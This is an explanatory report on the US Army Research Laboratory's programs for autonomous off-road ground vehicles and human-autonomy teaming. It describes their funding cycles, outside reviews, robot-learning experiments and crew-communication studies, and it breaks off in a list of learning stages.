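# The US Army Research Laboratory's programs on AI for maneuver and human-autonomy teaming

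## The three programs: aims, organization and partners

The US Army Research Laboratory (ARL), headquartered in Adelphi, Maryland, is the Army's laboratory for fundamental research. It belongs to the Combat Capabilities Development Command (DEVCOM), alongside centers that develop vehicles, armaments and soldiers' equipment. Around 2019, ARL grouped its highest-priority work into about ten "essential research programs" (ERPs). Two of them concern ground vehicles that drive themselves. Artificial Intelligence for Maneuver and Mobility (AIMM) aims to make such vehicles able to travel off-road and choose sensibly where to go. Human Autonomy Teaming (HAT) focuses on the soldiers who would have to work with them. A funding program, Scalable, Adaptive and Resilient Autonomy (SARA), pays universities and companies to improve the software that ARL's robots run.

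### From research areas to research programs

In March 2017 Philip Perconti, then ARL's acting director, presented nine "essential research areas" for the Army of 2050. *Army laboratory shapes future research* (McNally, 2017) gives the full list, which was broad. One area was artificial intelligence and machine learning, another was "Human Agent Teaming", and a third was "Discovery".

Two years later the areas had become programs, mostly with narrower names. *Army Modernization and CCDC-ARL* (Lane, 2019) listed eleven, counting "Discovery", and tied them to the Army's modernization priorities. The general AI area had apparently narrowed to AI for moving vehicles. By October 2019, Perconti put the number at ten in an interview summarized in DSIAC's *SPECIAL REPORT* (2019). The set then changed little. *ARL Overview* (Ploskonka, 2024) again showed ten programs, nine of which, including AIMM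 and HAT, had been on Lane's slide.

ARL organizes most of its research into eleven "competencies", standing fields of expertise such as energy sciences or weapons sciences. ERPs cut across them. The Army Research Laboratory's *What We Do* describes ERPs as actively managed programs that draw on several disciplines, with a plan built around an outcome and "quantifiable research goals". Unlike a competency, which can continue indefinitely, an ERP is meant to reach its planned outcome, and an outsider could in principle check whether it has.

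### AIMM: driving where there is no road

In the Army Research Laboratory's *Army researchers augment combat vehicles with AI* (2020), John Fossaceca, then AIMM's manager, said he wanted full autonomy because a soldier who steers an unmanned vehicle by remote control has to look at a screen and cannot watch for the enemy.

The program has two lines of effort, mobility and context-aware decision making. Mobility covers navigating off-road at the speeds military operations need and reaching a position that gives the vehicle's own side an advantage. Context-aware decision making requires software to interpret a scene by combining several sources of information, and to estimate how uncertain the result is. Fossaceca gave the example of a route blocked by either a fallen tree, which the vehicle may just need to drive around, or sandbags, which may indicate an ambush that the system should warn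 the driver about.

Commercial self-driving technology is of limited use off-road. A car on a public road can follow lane markings, signs and traffic rules, and its hard problems are other cars and pedestrians. A forest or desert has no such guidance, so the software has to estimate traversability, meaning how safely and how fast a given vehicle can cross a given piece of ground. Tall grass may hide a ditch, and a slope that holds a light robot may not hold a heavy one.

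The other difficulty is training data. Developers of self-driving cars can collect enormous amounts of driving data on roads much like the ones their customers will use. The Army cannot gather examples in advance from every place where it might fight, so AIMM set a near-term objective of mobility with very little data collected beforehand. A robot that drives well only in the woods where its designers trained it would not meet that objective.

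### The autonomy stack

AIMM's results accumulate in an autonomy stack, the layered software that lets a robot drive itself. ARL describes the ground version in its funding notice for SARA, the Army Research Laboratory's *Scalable Adaptive Resilient Autonomy (SARA)*. It runs on the Robot Operating System, a common framework for connecting robot software, and has four main parts:

- **Perception** takes camera images and lidar point clouds (lidar measures distance with laser pulses) and labels what they contain, down to the class of each pixel.
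- **Simultaneous localization and mapping** builds a map while working out where the robot is on it. The software keeps a graph of past positions linked by measurements and adjusts the whole graph until the measurements fit together as well as possible. This is what allows driving with poor GPS or none.
- **Metric planning and execution** turns a coordinate into movement. A global planner finds a route, a local planner shapes the next stretch of trajectory, and an executor sequences planning and control.
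- **Symbolic planning** deals in objects instead of coordinates. An order to go near a particular object passes through a behavior tree, a branching structure of conditions and actions, and becomes a goal for the metric planner.

These parts use a world model, a continuously updated record of the terrain and objects around the robot. ARL has a separate stack for small drones.

Researchers can replace, modify or add a module without changing the rest, and ARL expects them to show by experiment that the change helped. The obvious experiment is to compare the stack with and without the new module. This gives decent evidence about the module but much weaker evidence about how well the whole vehicle would drive in an operation.

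The stack came out of the Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance, a research effort shared among the Army, universities and industry. According to DVIDS, the US military's media distribution service, the alliance ran for a decade from 2009, and HAT also continues work that it started. Learning from people was already a theme of the alliance. When AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, reported on it, Stuart Young, then AIMM's manager, wanted robots that could learn quickly from human demonstration.

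### HAT: smaller crews that can rearrange themselves

In the Army Research Laboratory's *Researchers strive to make AI a Soldiers' trusted ally* (2020), Amar Marathe, then HAT's manager, described the weakness of AI that motivates the program. AI systems process large volumes of data quickly but "tend to fall apart" when the environment changes. People are slower but adapt better. Marathe hoped that a team of both would keep the strengths and offset some of the weaknesses. This hypothesis could be wrong, because a crew that trusts the software at the wrong moments, or spends its time supervising it, may do worse than a crew without it. The program had teams working on shared understanding, coordination and rapid adaptation. Carnegie Mellon University, Columbia University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were partners on theories of how mixed teams function.

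ARL has described HAT's four research areas in two ways. The earlier wording appears in a recruitment notice for research associates, the Army Research Laboratory's *Understanding and Quantifying Human-Autonomy Shared Situational Awareness*:

- enabling soldiers to predict AI;
- quantifying soldiers' understanding for AI (apparently, putting what soldiers understand into a form that software can use);
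- soldier-guided adaptation of AI;
- characterizing the performance of soldiers and autonomy together.

The later wording comes from the program's own page, the Army Research Laboratory's *Human Autonomy Teaming (HAT)*, which attaches a practical question to each area:

- resource allocation, or how a team should divide mental and computing effort;
- human-guided machine learning, or how soldiers can retrain autonomous systems in the field, using demonstrations, interventions or ratings;
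- team assessment, or how to judge a mixed team without costly, scripted tests;
- team evolution from mission to mission, or how the data from one mission can help plan the next.

Adaptation and performance measurement remain under new names. Learning between missions and dividing the work replace prediction and understanding as headings. HAT's focus seems to have moved from what one soldier knows about one machine toward how a whole crew operates. The older questions still matter, because soldiers can hardly divide work sensibly with a system whose behavior they cannot predict.

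According to the later page, ARL expects future combat vehicles to have fewer soldiers per system than present ones, with more for each soldier to do. It therefore proposes software-defined crew stations. In an ordinary armored vehicle, the driver's and gunner's seats each have their own controls. With interchangeable stations, a crew could shift driving, fire control or target recognition from one seat to another, or to an AI system, as the workload changes. INFORMS, ARL's simulator of vehicle crew stations, is intended partly for testing such arrangements.

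ARL aims for mixed teams that perform as well as teams of soldiers, but with fewer people. It also wants them to be more resilient, quicker to reorganize and less exposed to risk. The page gives no figures for these aims, and Fossaceca's 2020 account of AIMM had no numerical target either. The ERPs' quantifiable goals may exist as numbers, but their absence from these public descriptions makes the programs harder to judge from outside.

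### SARA: a new competition for each problem

ARL buys research through SARA. In May 2020 it announced $2.9 million in first-year funding for eight partners (*Army awards nearly $3M to push research boundaries in off-road autonomy*, 2020). Six were universities: Indiana University, the Colorado School of Mines, the University of California, Berkeley, and the universities of Washington, Rochester and Delaware. The other two were GE Research and the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. An even split would have given each about $360,000, enough for a small research team but far too little for a vehicle. ARL aligned this first round with AIMM and named two predecessors, the Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance and an older alliance on very small robots.

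The program holds a competition in each one-year cycle. ARL amends the same funding notice with a new topic and invites proposals for 12-month "seedling" projects. Successful projects can then win extensions of up to a year each, for a maximum of three more years, and so last up to four years in total.

| Cycle | Topic | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off-road autonomous maneuver | Fast planning under uncertainty and risk |
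| 2 | Autonomous complex terrain maneuver | Dense vegetation and forest |
| 3 | Long-duration autonomous maneuver | Large separation distances |
| 4 | Resilient autonomous maneuver | Lost communications and changes of terrain |

Cycle 1 began with the 2020 awards. In June 2021 ARL was still planning Cycle 2, which it then intended to cover dry riverbeds and slippery slopes as well. It opened Cycle 4 on April 11, 2024, took proposals until May 17 and scheduled the awards for November 1. If the cycles had run annually, the fourth would have begun in 2023, so the schedule slipped at some point. ARL expected to spend $2.5 million on Cycle 4, no increase over earlier funding. It asked for applied solutions in that cycle and excluded basic research, although in 2021 it had presented SARA as a way to speed up fundamental science.

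Unlike an ordinary grant, SARA requires partners to put their code into ARL's stack and show it working on ARL's machines, though they may develop it on their own robots. Brett Piekarski, a senior scientist at the laboratory, explained in the Army Research Laboratory's *Army program introduces new software for robot autonomy* (2021) that code a university writes for its own software and platform does not transfer readily to Army vehicles. The main ground robot is the Clearpath Warthog, a wheeled vehicle with a top speed of 5 meters per second. Cycle 4 added four-legged robots, which had to handle at least three kinds of difficult ground. ARL planned to hold that cycle's trials at its Robotics Research Collaboration Campus (R2C2), about 500 acres of woods, fields and mock urban terrain at Graces Quarters, Maryland.

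Cycle 4 also shows that ARL thinks a capable robot should cover distances on the order of kilometers through forest, with intermittent or no GPS, with an outdated map or none, and without depending on a communications link. ARL staff proposed scoring whole systems on how often and for how long a person has to step in, how far and how long the robot goes between interventions, and how its speed compares with that of a single remotely driven robot. These measures are sensible because they account for human help, which is easy to miss in a video of a successful run.

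ARL said in 2021 that it would explore using the cycle model for other ERPs. Tactical Behaviors for Autonomous Maneuver, a later funding program on tactical movement, adapted the model.

### How the outside reviews work

Much of the public information about these programs comes from ARL's own press office, so outside assessments are especially important. The main ones come from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government. A board of experts assesses the quality of ARL's science with the help of up to eleven panels, one for each competency. Panel members visit the laboratory, see presentations and facilities, and report to the board, which writes the assessment. For the *2023 Assessment of the DEVCOM Army Research Laboratory* (2024), the panels considered nine set questions.

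ARL commissions these reviews and has paid for them, according to the front matter of the National Academies' *2019-2020 Assessment of the Army Research Laboratory*. It also sees the text before publication. Footnotes in the National Academies' *2022 Assessment of the DEVCOM Army Research Laboratory* (2024) mark descriptions of the laboratory that were clarified or corrected after the text was released to the sponsor. The findings still have value, and the panels do criticize. A more serious limit is that the board assesses only the projects ARL presents. In the 2019–2020 review, the National Academies warned that these projects did not give a representative picture of the laboratory's work.

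Another problem is that the panels assess competencies, not programs such as AIMM and HAT. HAT is closest to Humans in Complex Systems, which a panel reviewed in 2022, but that competency also includes neuroscience and brain–computer interfaces. AIMM is closest to Military Information Sciences, which was reviewed in 2023 and covers "physical autonomy" among other things. On ARL's advice, the 2023 panels did not try to separate the work of the directorate that manages the ERPs from research that the Army Research Office funds elsewhere. Praise or criticism of a competency therefore applies to AIMM or HAT only where a particular project links the competency to the program.

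### ARL and the programs in 2026

Both programs were running in April 2025, when their managers described them in the Army Research Laboratory's *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy* (2025). AIMM, managed by Udam Silva, now included human-guided machine learning and tactical behaviors such as using cover and keeping formation. HAT, managed by Brandon Perelman, was building tools that connect mission planning, execution and review, so that soldiers can find out when and why an autonomous system deviated. AIMM was also working with Overland AI, a company that grew out of the partnerships described above. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army partnerships prepare academia for industry success in ground autonomy* (2026) reports that ARL approached Byron Boots about off-road driving in 2018, when he was showing research on small radio-controlled cars, and that he co-founded the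 company in 2022.

That article, from April 2026, does not mention AIMM or HAT by name, and neither does the Army Research Laboratory's *DEVCOM hosts Singapore Army general, promotes international research collaboration* (2026), from July. The July article describes joint experiments with air and ground robots at R2C2 and quotes an official of ARL's Information, Autonomy and Teaming Sciences Division. Vance (2026) reported in *Army Research Lab Demos AI & Soldier-Autonomous Teaming* that the laboratory held an Autonomy and Robotics Day at Graces Quarters on August 27, with soldier-robot teaming among the themes. The research is clearly continuing, but it is less certain whether the two ERPs still organize it.

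The Army has rearranged the commands above the laboratory. DEVCOM had reported to Army Futures Command. In February 2026 the Army activated a Futures and Concepts Command under its new Transformation and Training Command (Borgeson, 2026, *U.S. Army Futures and Concepts Command activated under T2COM*), and by July the Army Research Laboratory (2026) described itself as under both commands. Kimberly Ploskonka had become the laboratory's acting director on June 15.

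That arrangement lasted until the fall. On October 1 Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (Scanlon 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*). The Army's top officer then announced that Futures and Concepts Command, ARL's parent organization, would take the new name (Sampson 2026, *LaNeve to industry*). It is to be the Army's component of a new Autonomous Warfare Command in the Defense Department (Myers 2026, *Army converts Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy Command*). An Army spokesperson told Scanlon's outlet that details of the new command's structure and mission would come later.

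## Robot experiments in unfamiliar terrain

To meet AIMM's goal of driving off-road with little prior data, ARL researchers and their university partners have mostly tried to have robots learn from a small amount of human driving, 52 seconds in one experiment and three minutes in another. A conventional planner still chooses the robot's movements, and only some of the numbers it uses are learned.

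Many of the tests took place in mazes, hallways or simulators, so they are better evidence about the methods than about off-road driving. It is also uncertain how much of the work can be credited to AIMM or SARA. The acknowledgments in the papers on parameter learning, risk-averse reward learning and speed maps name ARL or the Army Research Office, its arm for funding outside research, but neither program.

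### Adaptive Planner Parameter Learning

A robot's local planner has settings such as the robot's maximum speed, the number of candidate motions to consider and the margin to keep around obstacles. Settings that suit an open space can leave a robot stuck in a narrow corridor, and an expert normally tunes them by trial and error. Adaptive Planner Parameter Learning (APPL), a project of ARL and the University of Texas at Austin, keeps the planner and learns the settings from people who don't need to understand how it works.

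Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *APPLD*, began with demonstrations. The method has four steps:

1. A person drives the robot through the environment by remote control while it records its sensor readings and the person's commands.
2. An algorithm finds the points where the readings or the driving change and cuts the recording there. Each piece is a "context", such as a corridor.
3. For each context, an optimizer searches for the settings that bring the planner's commands closest to the person's.
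4. A small neural network learns to recognize the contexts from lidar data, so that the robot can switch settings as it drives.

In the third step, the optimizer chooses the settings θ that minimize

Σ (a − G(x, θ))ᵀ H (a − G(x, θ))

Here x is the robot's state at one moment of the recording, a is the person's command at that moment, and G(x, θ) is the command the planner would have given. H sets the relative weight of errors in speed and turning, and the sum runs over the whole context. The optimizer needs only the planner's outputs, so the method can work with different planners.

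The team tested it on a Clearpath Jackal, a small four-wheeled robot with a top speed of 2 meters per second, in a custom-built maze. The baselines included the manufacturer's default settings and a single set of settings learned for the whole maze, without contexts. Each entry below is the average time in seconds over ten trials, except the human driver's, which is from one run. A failed trial counts as 60 seconds.

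| Part of the maze | Human driver | Default | One learned set | Learned by context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved walls | 12.1 | 30.2 | 55.1 (9 failures) | 9.4 |
| Obstacle field | 9.0 | 12.3 | 60.0 (10 failures) | 7.7 |
| Narrow corridor | 24.1 | 49.5 (8 failures) | 60.0 (10 failures) | 19.1 |
| Open space | 7.3 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 7.2 |

Part of the gain came simply from raising the robot's speed limit in the open space from the default 0.5 meters per second to 1.59. The corridor result is more impressive. The robot stopped getting stuck there after the method halved the speed limit to 0.25 meters per second and had the planner consider about three times as many turning speeds. However, the optimization took about eight hours on a laptop, which is too long for a soldier who needs the robot immediately.

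*APPL* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) added ways for a robot to learn with less human effort. In one of them, learning from interventions, a person follows the robot and takes over only where it fails or drives badly. The robot learns settings for those places and returns to the defaults whenever its context classifier is not confident. Four interventions cut the average time on a physical obstacle course from 134 seconds to 71, and on a second course from 109 to 59. The robot was slightly slower after learning from a full demonstration (78 and 62 seconds), possibly because the person drove too cautiously in places where the defaults already worked. The second course was new to the robot but had similar features in a different order, so it was a fairly easy test of unfamiliar surroundings.

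A broader test used 300 simulated obstacle courses. Learning from interventions made the robot significantly faster than it was with the defaults in 44% of the courses and significantly slower in 3%.

In the feedback version, the person only rates the robot's driving. A model learns to predict the rating for each available group of settings, and the robot uses the group with the highest prediction. The robot finished an unseen physical course in 84 seconds with this method, compared with 151 seconds with the default settings and 86 with the intervention version. A fourth version, which used reinforcement learning in simulation and no human help, finished another physical course in 34 seconds, compared with 43 for the demonstration version. Human input may therefore be less necessary where a good simulator exists, although a simulator of unknown terrain is hard to obtain. The claim that non-experts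 can teach the robot is plausible but needs a test with non-experts, because members of the research team did the driving in the demonstration and intervention experiments.

The National Academies' 2023 panel considered the work high in quality and strongly preferred it to learning navigation from scratch. But it pointed out that the researchers had promised more robust navigation and reported navigation time instead. Xiao and colleagues timed the robot because getting stuck, backing up and colliding all make a run longer. They also counted failures, which is direct evidence of reliability, at least in one maze. The panel wanted broader evidence, including tests of recovery from noisy sensors and from hardware or software faults, which were outside the scope of both papers.

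The panel also described the setting as "curated indoor environments" and recommended trials on ARL's robots. It suggested connecting APPL with AIMM's off-road trials, so the two were apparently still separate in 2023. Members of the Austin group had already worked on rough ground in *Learning Inverse Kinodynamics for Accurate High-Speed Off-Road Navigation on Unstructured Terrain* (2021), under the same Army Research Office agreement as APPL. That method learns how a vehicle responds to commands rather than which planner settings to use, so it does not address the panel's recommendations. It is unclear whether later APPL work does.

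### Learning which terrain to prefer

APPL's experiments dealt with obstacles on flat floors. Off-road, a robot also has to choose between surfaces, and the right choice may depend on the mission. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's surface preferences from the routes they drive.

Wigness, Rogers and Navarro-Serment (2022), in *Robot navigation from human demonstration*, describe ARL's version, developed with Carnegie Mellon University. The method projects the perception software's pixel labels onto a grid of the ground. Every grid cell s then has a list of features φ(s), such as grass, road or obstacle, each marked 1 if present and 0 if absent. The reward for entering a cell is linear in these features:

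R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

The method has to learn the weights w. Many sets of weights could explain the same drive, so it uses the principle of maximum entropy, which adds no assumptions beyond what the demonstrations show. It treats a route's probability as proportional to the exponential of its total reward, and adjusts the weights until the model's expected amount of each terrain matches the amount in the person's routes. If the person used more road than the model predicts, the weight for road goes up. The finished weights turn the grid into a cost map, and an ordinary planner searches it for the lowest-cost route.

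In tests at several outdoor sites, Wigness and colleagues found that a few demonstrated routes were enough to teach a real robot several behaviors. They also added a way for a teammate to correct the robot during operation.

If the training area contains no mud, the method leaves the weight for mud at its starting value, usually zero. Grass that the driver avoided gets a negative weight, so the robot will choose mud over grass even though it has no data on mud. Ellis, Wigness and colleagues tried to correct this in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021). Their method computes the probability of each of 64 possible sets of weights, given the demonstrations and a prior belief. It then measures the uncertainty of each terrain's weight on a scale from 0 to 1. If the uncertainty is above a chosen threshold, the terrain gets the worst allowed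 weight; otherwise, it gets the average of the possible weights.

The experiment used a simulated Clearpath Warthog in a virtual village. A person demonstrated driving on asphalt in an area without mud, and the robot then had to cross areas with mud. The baseline was ordinary maximum-entropy learning. One version of the new method began with a nearly uniform prior, and the other with a prior that already favored some terrains over others. The table gives the share of the route in mud, averaged over five runs, and the change in route length from the baseline.

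| Test | Baseline | Uniform prior | Informed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 21% (3% longer) | 6% (5% longer) |
| 2 | 17% | 0% (63% longer) | 0% (61% longer) |
| 3 | 90% | 0% (2% shorter) | 0% (6% longer) |

The risk-averse rule itself did not produce these large improvements. The threshold was 0.99, and the uncertainty about mud was 0.98 with the uniform prior and 0.80 with the informed one, so mud received an average of the possible weights instead of the worst one. Because the allowed weights ran from −2 to 1, the average for an unknown terrain was negative before any learning, whereas the baseline left mud at zero. With a somewhat lower threshold, the uniform version would have given grass and mud the same weight of −2, and the robot could not have distinguished a disliked surface from an unknown one.

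The simulator also supplied perfect terrain labels, and the robot mapped each area before the test. The experiments therefore tested driving on unfamiliar types of terrain, but not driving without a map.

At the 2023 review, ARL presented a poster on inverse reinforcement learning with linear weights and uncertainty, apparently a continuation of this work. The National Academies' panel noted that the results so far came from simulation and that the methods did not seem novel. It doubted that grid models would transfer well to realistic outdoor settings and questioned their usefulness when perception is uncertain. The outdoor tests by Wigness and colleagues partly address these concerns for the basic method, but they did not include the risk-averse version, and it is unclear whether anyone has since tested that version outdoors.

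Two papers from 2023 address parts of the criticism. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* does not assume perfect perception and models a terrain classifier that is right 90% of the time, though again with a simulated robot. *STERLING* relies less on terrain labels because it learns a representation of terrain from a robot's experience. In a test with bush, grass and sidewalk, the robot followed two different sets of operator preferences, while two competing methods each failed to follow at least one.

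Most methods that learn their own terrain representations still have to be retrained when preferences change. *Terrain Costmap Generation via Scaled Preference Conditioning* (2025), a joint paper from the University of Texas at Austin and ARL, addresses this by making the preferences an adjustable input. That would suit the Army, since a unit's priority may change from speed in the morning to concealment at night.

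### Planning for the bad outcomes

A terrain label such as "vegetation" may cover both bushes that a robot can push through and bushes that stop it. *Risk-Aware Off-Road Navigation via a Learned Speed Distribution Map* (Cai, Everett and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and ARL, replaced the single score for each terrain type with a range of possible speeds.

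The method first collects examples of the commanded speed, the terrain type and the speed the robot actually reached. A small neural network trained on these examples takes the terrain and the command and predicts the probability that the robot's actual speed will fall in each of ten ranges. For vegetation, the prediction has one peak near the commanded speed and another near zero, so the average falls between them, at a speed the robot rarely travels.

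To account for the lower peak, the planner uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average speed in the slowest fraction α of cases. Formally, CVaR is (1/α) ∫ VaR(τ) dτ for τ from 0 to α, where VaR(τ), the value at risk, is the speed below which a fraction τ of outcomes fall. When α is 1, CVaR is the ordinary average.

The map then combines caution with the average:

risk-adjusted speed = β × CVaR + (1 − β) × average speed

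The planner divides the distance of each step by this speed to estimate the travel time. An operator can make the robot more or less cautious by changing β, without retraining.

In an invented example, two routes are each 34 meters long. On the dirt route, the robot travels at 1.5 meters per second half the time and 2.5 the other half. On the route through bushes, it travels at 2.5 meters per second in 80% of attempts and gets stuck, at speed 0, in the other 20%. Both routes average 2 meters per second, so a planner that uses averages estimates 17 seconds for either. With α = 0.1, CVaR is 1.5 for the dirt and 0 for the bushes. With β = 0.6, the risk-adjusted speeds are 1.7 and 0.8, which raises the estimated times to 20 and 42.5 seconds, so the planner chooses the dirt route.

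Cai and colleagues tested the method with ARL's autonomy stack on a simulated Warthog. About a quarter of the bushes in the virtual environment were impassable, and the software could not distinguish them from harmless grass. The training data came from three minutes of joystick driving. The robot then had to reach goals up to about 35 meters away in an unseen area within 40 seconds. It succeeded in 42% of trials with β = 0, which means planning on the average alone, and in 72% with β = 0.6, though at a moderately lower average speed. Very high values of β made the robot too cautious.

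The comparison is fair because only the treatment of risk changed. It also measures success, which is closer to the robustness that the 2023 panel wanted ARL's projects to consider formally. However, more than a quarter of short trips failed even at the better setting, and the simulator supplied the training labels and speeds, which a real robot would have to estimate.

Later research moved from speed to traction, roughly how much of a commanded motion the vehicle achieves. *Probabilistic Traversability Model for Risk-Aware Motion Planning in Off-Road Environments* (2022) compares two uses of CVaR. One simulates each candidate plan under many possible traction values and scores it by its worst results. The other first computes a pessimistic traction value and simulates each plan with only that value, which takes less computation. *EVORA* (2023) develops both methods and notes that the first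 can require a prohibitive amount of computation on large maps.

### What SARA announced after its first year

SARA, which pays outside teams to add code to ARL's stack, was supposed to show results quickly. Its manager, Eric Spero, expected improvements over a baseline within nine months, according to AFCEA's *Army Scientists Tap Partners for Next Stage of Robotics Technologies*. In June 2021 the Army Research Laboratory announced "significant improvements" in adaptive sensor calibration, uncertainty models and efficient local planning. The more specific results included:

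- a calibration algorithm that reduces the build-up of position error over long distances;
- a local planner that allows for uncertain vehicle motion when the software misclassifies the ground;
- a control algorithm for driving fast through narrow passages;
- algorithms for driving through places that the existing stack treated as obstacles.

ARL said it had assessed such capabilities in simulation and in real-world settings. The announcement gives no figures or baselines and does not link the results to particular partners or papers, so it is unclear how large the "significant" gain was or in which setting it was measured.

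The calibration result probably came from a University of Delaware team. The university's *SARA* page describes the team's work on calibration, localization and active sensing and includes a video of a Jackal robot driving a campus trail without a map or GPS. The page lists no papers or measurements. It gives a budget of $976,409 for nine months, about a third of SARA's $2.9 million in first-year funding, so ARL evidently did not fund the eight partners equally.

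The local planner sounds much like the speed distribution map, which also deals with misleading terrain labels. But the similarity is weak evidence that the paper came from SARA, because the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was not among the first-year partners.

### A recent outdoor test

*Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) reports field experiments in which a Warthog robot used ARL's software stack, Phoenix, at speeds of up to 2 meters per second, less than half the robot's maximum. A new long-range planner produces a series of waypoints from the robot's position to the goal. Phoenix estimates the robot's position from lidar and inertial measurements, builds a local cost map and steers around obstacles between the waypoints.

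The paper argues that offline tests miss the main problems in real deployments, such as modules that fail to work together. This is also a good reason to discount the simulated results above. The experiment used Phoenix, which connects it to ARL's software but does not establish that AIMM or SARA funded the work.

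## Experiments with people and autonomous teammates

A robot that drives well may still be a poor teammate, so HAT research needs evidence about how people perform alongside autonomous systems. Little of that evidence is public. In the best-documented experiment, four participants taught a simulated drone to land. The clearest data on service members come from one crew of soldiers and one of Marines. Several other studies are part of ARL's wider human research rather than HAT, and the National Academies' reviews are the main public account of them.

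### The INFORMS simulator

The Information for Mixed Squads Laboratory (INFORMS) is a simulator at Aberdeen Proving Ground, Maryland, with two seven-person crew stations. HAT uses it, but the National Academies' panels reviewed it as part of ARL's wider human research.

The 14 seats in INFORMS match one concept for a platoon in the Army's Next Generation Combat Vehicle program. Huang, Cooke and colleagues describe the platoon in *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (2020) as two sections, each with one crewed vehicle and two robotic ones. Two people operate each vehicle, a seventh may command the section, and all seven ride in the crewed vehicle. An Abrams tank has four soldiers for one system, while the new vehicles would have less than one soldier per system, counting drones and software agents, according to Lane and Rexwinkle's *Human Autonomy Teaming & the Information for Mixed Squads Laboratory*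 (2023). Researchers can use INFORMS to test whether a crew can manage so many systems.

Crews use the same control interface as in the real vehicle and carry out attack, defense, security and reconnaissance missions. They face unscripted human opponents, which makes the missions more realistic but harder to compare, because the enemy behaves differently each time.

The simulator collects data without interrupting the crew. Two playback tools support the after-action review, in which participants replay and discuss the mission. Analysts can use the tools to watch a team's behavior live or study its communications and interactions afterward. ARL also uses the review to annotate the data, which could be valuable because a recording often doesn't show why a crew acted as it did.

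The National Academies' 2022 panel called both tools outstanding. It thought researchers could also use INFORMS to measure eye movements, heart rate and brain activity in depth, which is hard to do in the field. But it found that security restrictions made the laboratory's software difficult to update, which seriously hindered the people working there. The 2019 panel worried that such a realistic simulator might end up as a training facility. Neither the panels' assessments nor Lane and Rexwinkle's slides report results from an experiment with INFORMS crews.

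### Measuring a team by how it communicates

A mission's outcome is a poor measure of teamwork because other factors, such as luck, also affect it. Communication is an attractive alternative because crews already communicate as they work. In 2021 Anthony Baker, then a postdoctoral scientist at ARL, and colleagues from the laboratory and Arizona State University published a survey of 11 ways to assess team communication. Ellis (2021), in *Army, ASU publish human-autonomy communication tips*, links the work to human-autonomy teaming and sorts the approaches into four groups. The numbers below come from AFCEA's *Assessing Communications of Humans and Autonomous Systems*.

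| Aspect | Approaches | What researchers examine |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 4 | Who speaks to whom, and when |
| Dynamics | 2 | How the pattern of interaction changes over time |
| Emotion | 2 | Voice and facial expression |
| Content | 3 | Choice of words and subject matter |

The approaches need different data. Social network analysis, which maps the links between team members, needs only the sender and receiver of each message, although adding the time allows a finer analysis. Voice, facial expression and similarity of language are useful when researchers can capture only one kind of data.

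Baker applied the structural approach at Fort Benning, Georgia, where a crew of four soldiers and a crew of four Marines fired at targets on a gunnery range. He transcribed the audio and measured who spoke to whom, how often and when. Among the soldiers, exchanges between the commander and the gunner made up almost half of everything said, and the commander and the radar operator did not speak to each other. The Marines, who performed worse, spread their talk more evenly, with about 35% of it between the commander and the gunner.

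The soldiers had more experience of the task, as Baker pointed out, and this could explain both their score and their way of talking. With only two crews, the test cannot show whether experience or focused communication accounts for the score. The published account mentions no autonomous teammate, so this was a test of a measuring method rather than of human-autonomy teaming.

Trust and cohesion are harder to measure than the flow of messages, because a quiet crew may trust one another completely or may have stopped cooperating. Huang and colleagues at Arizona State and ARL proposed measures of trust based on communication, visual interactions and behavior, and measures of a team's workload, resilience and shared situational awareness. They interviewed two Army majors but had no access to crews experienced with robotic combat vehicles, and they said the measures still needed empirical tests.

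By 2022 ARL had metrics for cohesion, trust and warmth, and the National Academies' panel praised a presentation on cohesion in particular. The panel's report contains no scores and no evidence that a high score predicts a successful mission. Baker told AFCEA in an interview that predicting performance, trust or cohesion from communication was "sort of an open question".

Speed is another problem. Assessment in HAT is meant to be continuous so that a commander can act on it during a mission, but methods that depend on content often can't be used until someone transcribes the recording. Speech recognition works best with one clear speaker in a quiet room, but a combat vehicle is noisy and its crew members use jargon and talk over each other.

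### Crew interfaces

People who supervise a machine can lose concentration and intervene too late. Jessie Chen, a senior ARL scientist, cited accidents involving Tesla's and Uber's automated driving systems as examples in the U.S. Army's *Dr. Jessie Chen says human factors research can improve how Soldiers interact*. In 2014, she and her colleagues created a framework for "transparent" interfaces, which show a supervisor an AI system's intent, reasoning and next planned actions.

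ARL passed a transparent interface design to the Next Generation Combat Vehicle program. HAT also has a project on crew interfaces for soldiers who work with AI-enabled robotic tanks, according to DSIAC. Neither account includes data from participants. The vehicle program adopted the design, which suggests that its engineers found it useful, but only an experiment could show whether it helps crews notice a robot's mistakes sooner.

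One project in ARL's wider human research used augmented reality to study how people make decisions when information is uncertain. Across eight experiments, the researchers found no evidence that time pressure reverses people's preferences about risk. They also found that framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same options are worded differently, may diminish with experience of the task. If that is right, a short experiment with novices could exaggerate how much a display's wording would influence trained soldiers. The 2022 panel's summary does not give the number of participants.

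The panel was less happy with a helmet-mounted display for the new combat vehicles. The researcher seemed unaware of how big a problem simulator sickness is, and the panel recommended working with an Air Force laboratory that studies it.

### The cycle of learning

One way for soldiers to retrain machines in the field, as HAT intends, is the "cycle of learning". It came from ARL's wider human research and resembles the way a person teaches another person. Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern (2018), in *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction*, set out four stages:

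1. **Demonstration.** A person performs the task several times. The machine learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, by imitating the person. It also estimates the person's reward by inverse reinforcement learning.
2. **Intervention.** The machine attempts the task, and the person takes over when it is about to fail. The corrections join the training data. The machine also starts to train a "critic", a model that estimates how good an action is, from how much the person had to intervene.
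3. **Evaluation.** The person stops steering and only grades the machine's behavior. The grades improve the policy, the critic and the estimated reward.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** The machine practices without the person and refines its policy, using the reward it has learned in place of grades.

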